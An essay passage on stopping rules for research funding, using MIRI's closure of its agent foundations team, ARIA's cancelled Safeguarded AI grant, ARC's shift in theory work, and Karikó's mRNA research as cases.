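MIRI's agent foundations team had stayed the same size since 2020, and MIRI had made no effort to expand it. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it would part ways with the team. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. Senior leaders had considered changing the team's focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella. Demski recalled that the decision process took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. A rule for making the decision, agreed in advance, might have saved him some of that time.

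MIRI's leaders had lowered their estimate of the last step in the path, timing, and that estimate depended mostly on what AI companies were doing. No one had found a serious error in the theorems, and MIRI had not run out of money. In December 2024 it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years (MIRI, 2024).

MIRI could not have had all this evidence much earlier, because GPT-4 did not exist in 2018. But Open Philanthropy's advisers had warned in 2016 what fast progress in deep learning would mean for agent foundations. MIRI could have responded by setting a condition for closing the team, for instance that its researchers' median forecast fell below ten years. That condition would have been met by the 2023 poll, and staff would have known for years what would lead to the closure.

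### A grant cancelled before the deadline

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which develops mathematical tools for proving that a system will behave safely. In 2025 ARIA planned to give a single team £18 million to develop AI that could use those tools, with applications due on 1 October (*TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, 2025), but it then cancelled the competition.

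David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and independent measurements were consistent with this. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities he needed without his funding. Shortly before the deadline, he told two colleagues that he would probably choose no team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked what would happen if they just stopped. Dalrymple had not realised that he could stop, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

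He had seen four or five models in a row exceed his forecast. If each were equally likely to fall above or below it, five in a row would exceed it only 3% of the time. But one mistaken belief about the speed of progress would make him underestimate every model, so the five surprises are far from independent. They are good evidence that this belief was wrong, but three would have been nearly as good.

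ARIA could probably have decided whether to continue some months earlier, before the teams it had funded to write full proposals finished them. It had enough evidence by then and only needed to have set a date for the decision.

ARIA decided to redirect this work but keep the mathematics. It broadened the tools it was building and chose a nearer target, such as a firewall proven to work. It reasoned that information technology gives faster feedback, which matters more if there is less time. The cancelled grant also had a sound theory behind it, as far as anyone knows, but was cancelled because the work was no longer neglected.

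### A theory group changes its question

ARC has redirected its research without shutting anything down. It once studied how to estimate the chance that a trained model will do something very rare, such as cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, reports that methods based on a model's internals did better than running the model many times. The team then moved to theory about simpler networks, including ones with random weights.

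A researcher at ARC, speaking for himself, describes the conjecture that now guides its work. One way to estimate a network's average output over random inputs is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. Another is to calculate the answer from the weights, working out layer by layer how the numbers are distributed. ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some calculation of this kind does at least as well as sampling for the same computing time, averaged over random weights. For one simple type, ARC already has a method that does better than sampling.

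This is an improvement for a funder, because she can compare two methods on speed and accuracy. But random weights contain nothing that a network has learned. For its method to work on trained networks, ARC has to detect the structure that training adds and use it in the calculation. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". He gives no date, but Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. Naming a specific example and a month would turn these two remarks into a stopping rule.

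ARC has also given lower priority to its older hope of detecting when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons. Nobody has managed to turn this hope into a precise conjecture. A deadline for stating one might have led people to move to other problems sooner, but it could not have produced the new conjecture, because someone had to think of it first.

### Work that matured late

Any rule strict enough to stop bad programmes will sometimes stop a good one. A funder with a three-year rule would have dropped Katalin Karikó's work on using messenger RNA as a medicine long before it succeeded. Grant reviewers repeatedly turned her down, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. Ten years later, she and Drew Weissman showed how to keep the molecule from provoking a harmful immune reaction, which led to vaccines against Covid-19 and a Nobel Prize in 2023.

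Soares defended MIRI's patience with older examples in which a mostly correct intuition came long before the theory. Michael Faraday understood electromagnetism through intuitions that filled hundreds of pages of notes, and James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into a few equations. Archimedes did useful work in calculus some two thousand years before anyone made it a formal subject.

Faraday and Archimedes are weaker examples than they look, because both would have passed a checkpoint every few years even though neither had a finished theory. Faraday could show a visitor a current appearing in a wire when he moved a magnet, and Archimedes found areas and volumes that other mathematicians could check. Karikó is the better example, because her early results didn't persuade funders. She kept going because somebody else was willing to work with her.

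Funders should probably be free to reach different decisions about the same programme. If five funders would each wrongly reject a good programme 70% of the time, independently, all five would reject it only 17% of the time. They would also keep more bad programmes alive, so each funder still needs a threshold for stopping support. A programme that publishes as it goes is also much easier to revive. Engineers could rediscover Gallager's codes because he had published them. Nobody outside MIRI can pick up its private research where it stopped.

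Agent foundations research continued elsewhere after MIRI closed its team. A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter had asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI would drop the research people would need to do during one. By September 2026, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat had joined a new team at Resolution, an organisation that works on automating alignment research. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue similar research and try to speed it up with AI. He concedes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and thinks delaying the race towards superintelligence is more urgent.
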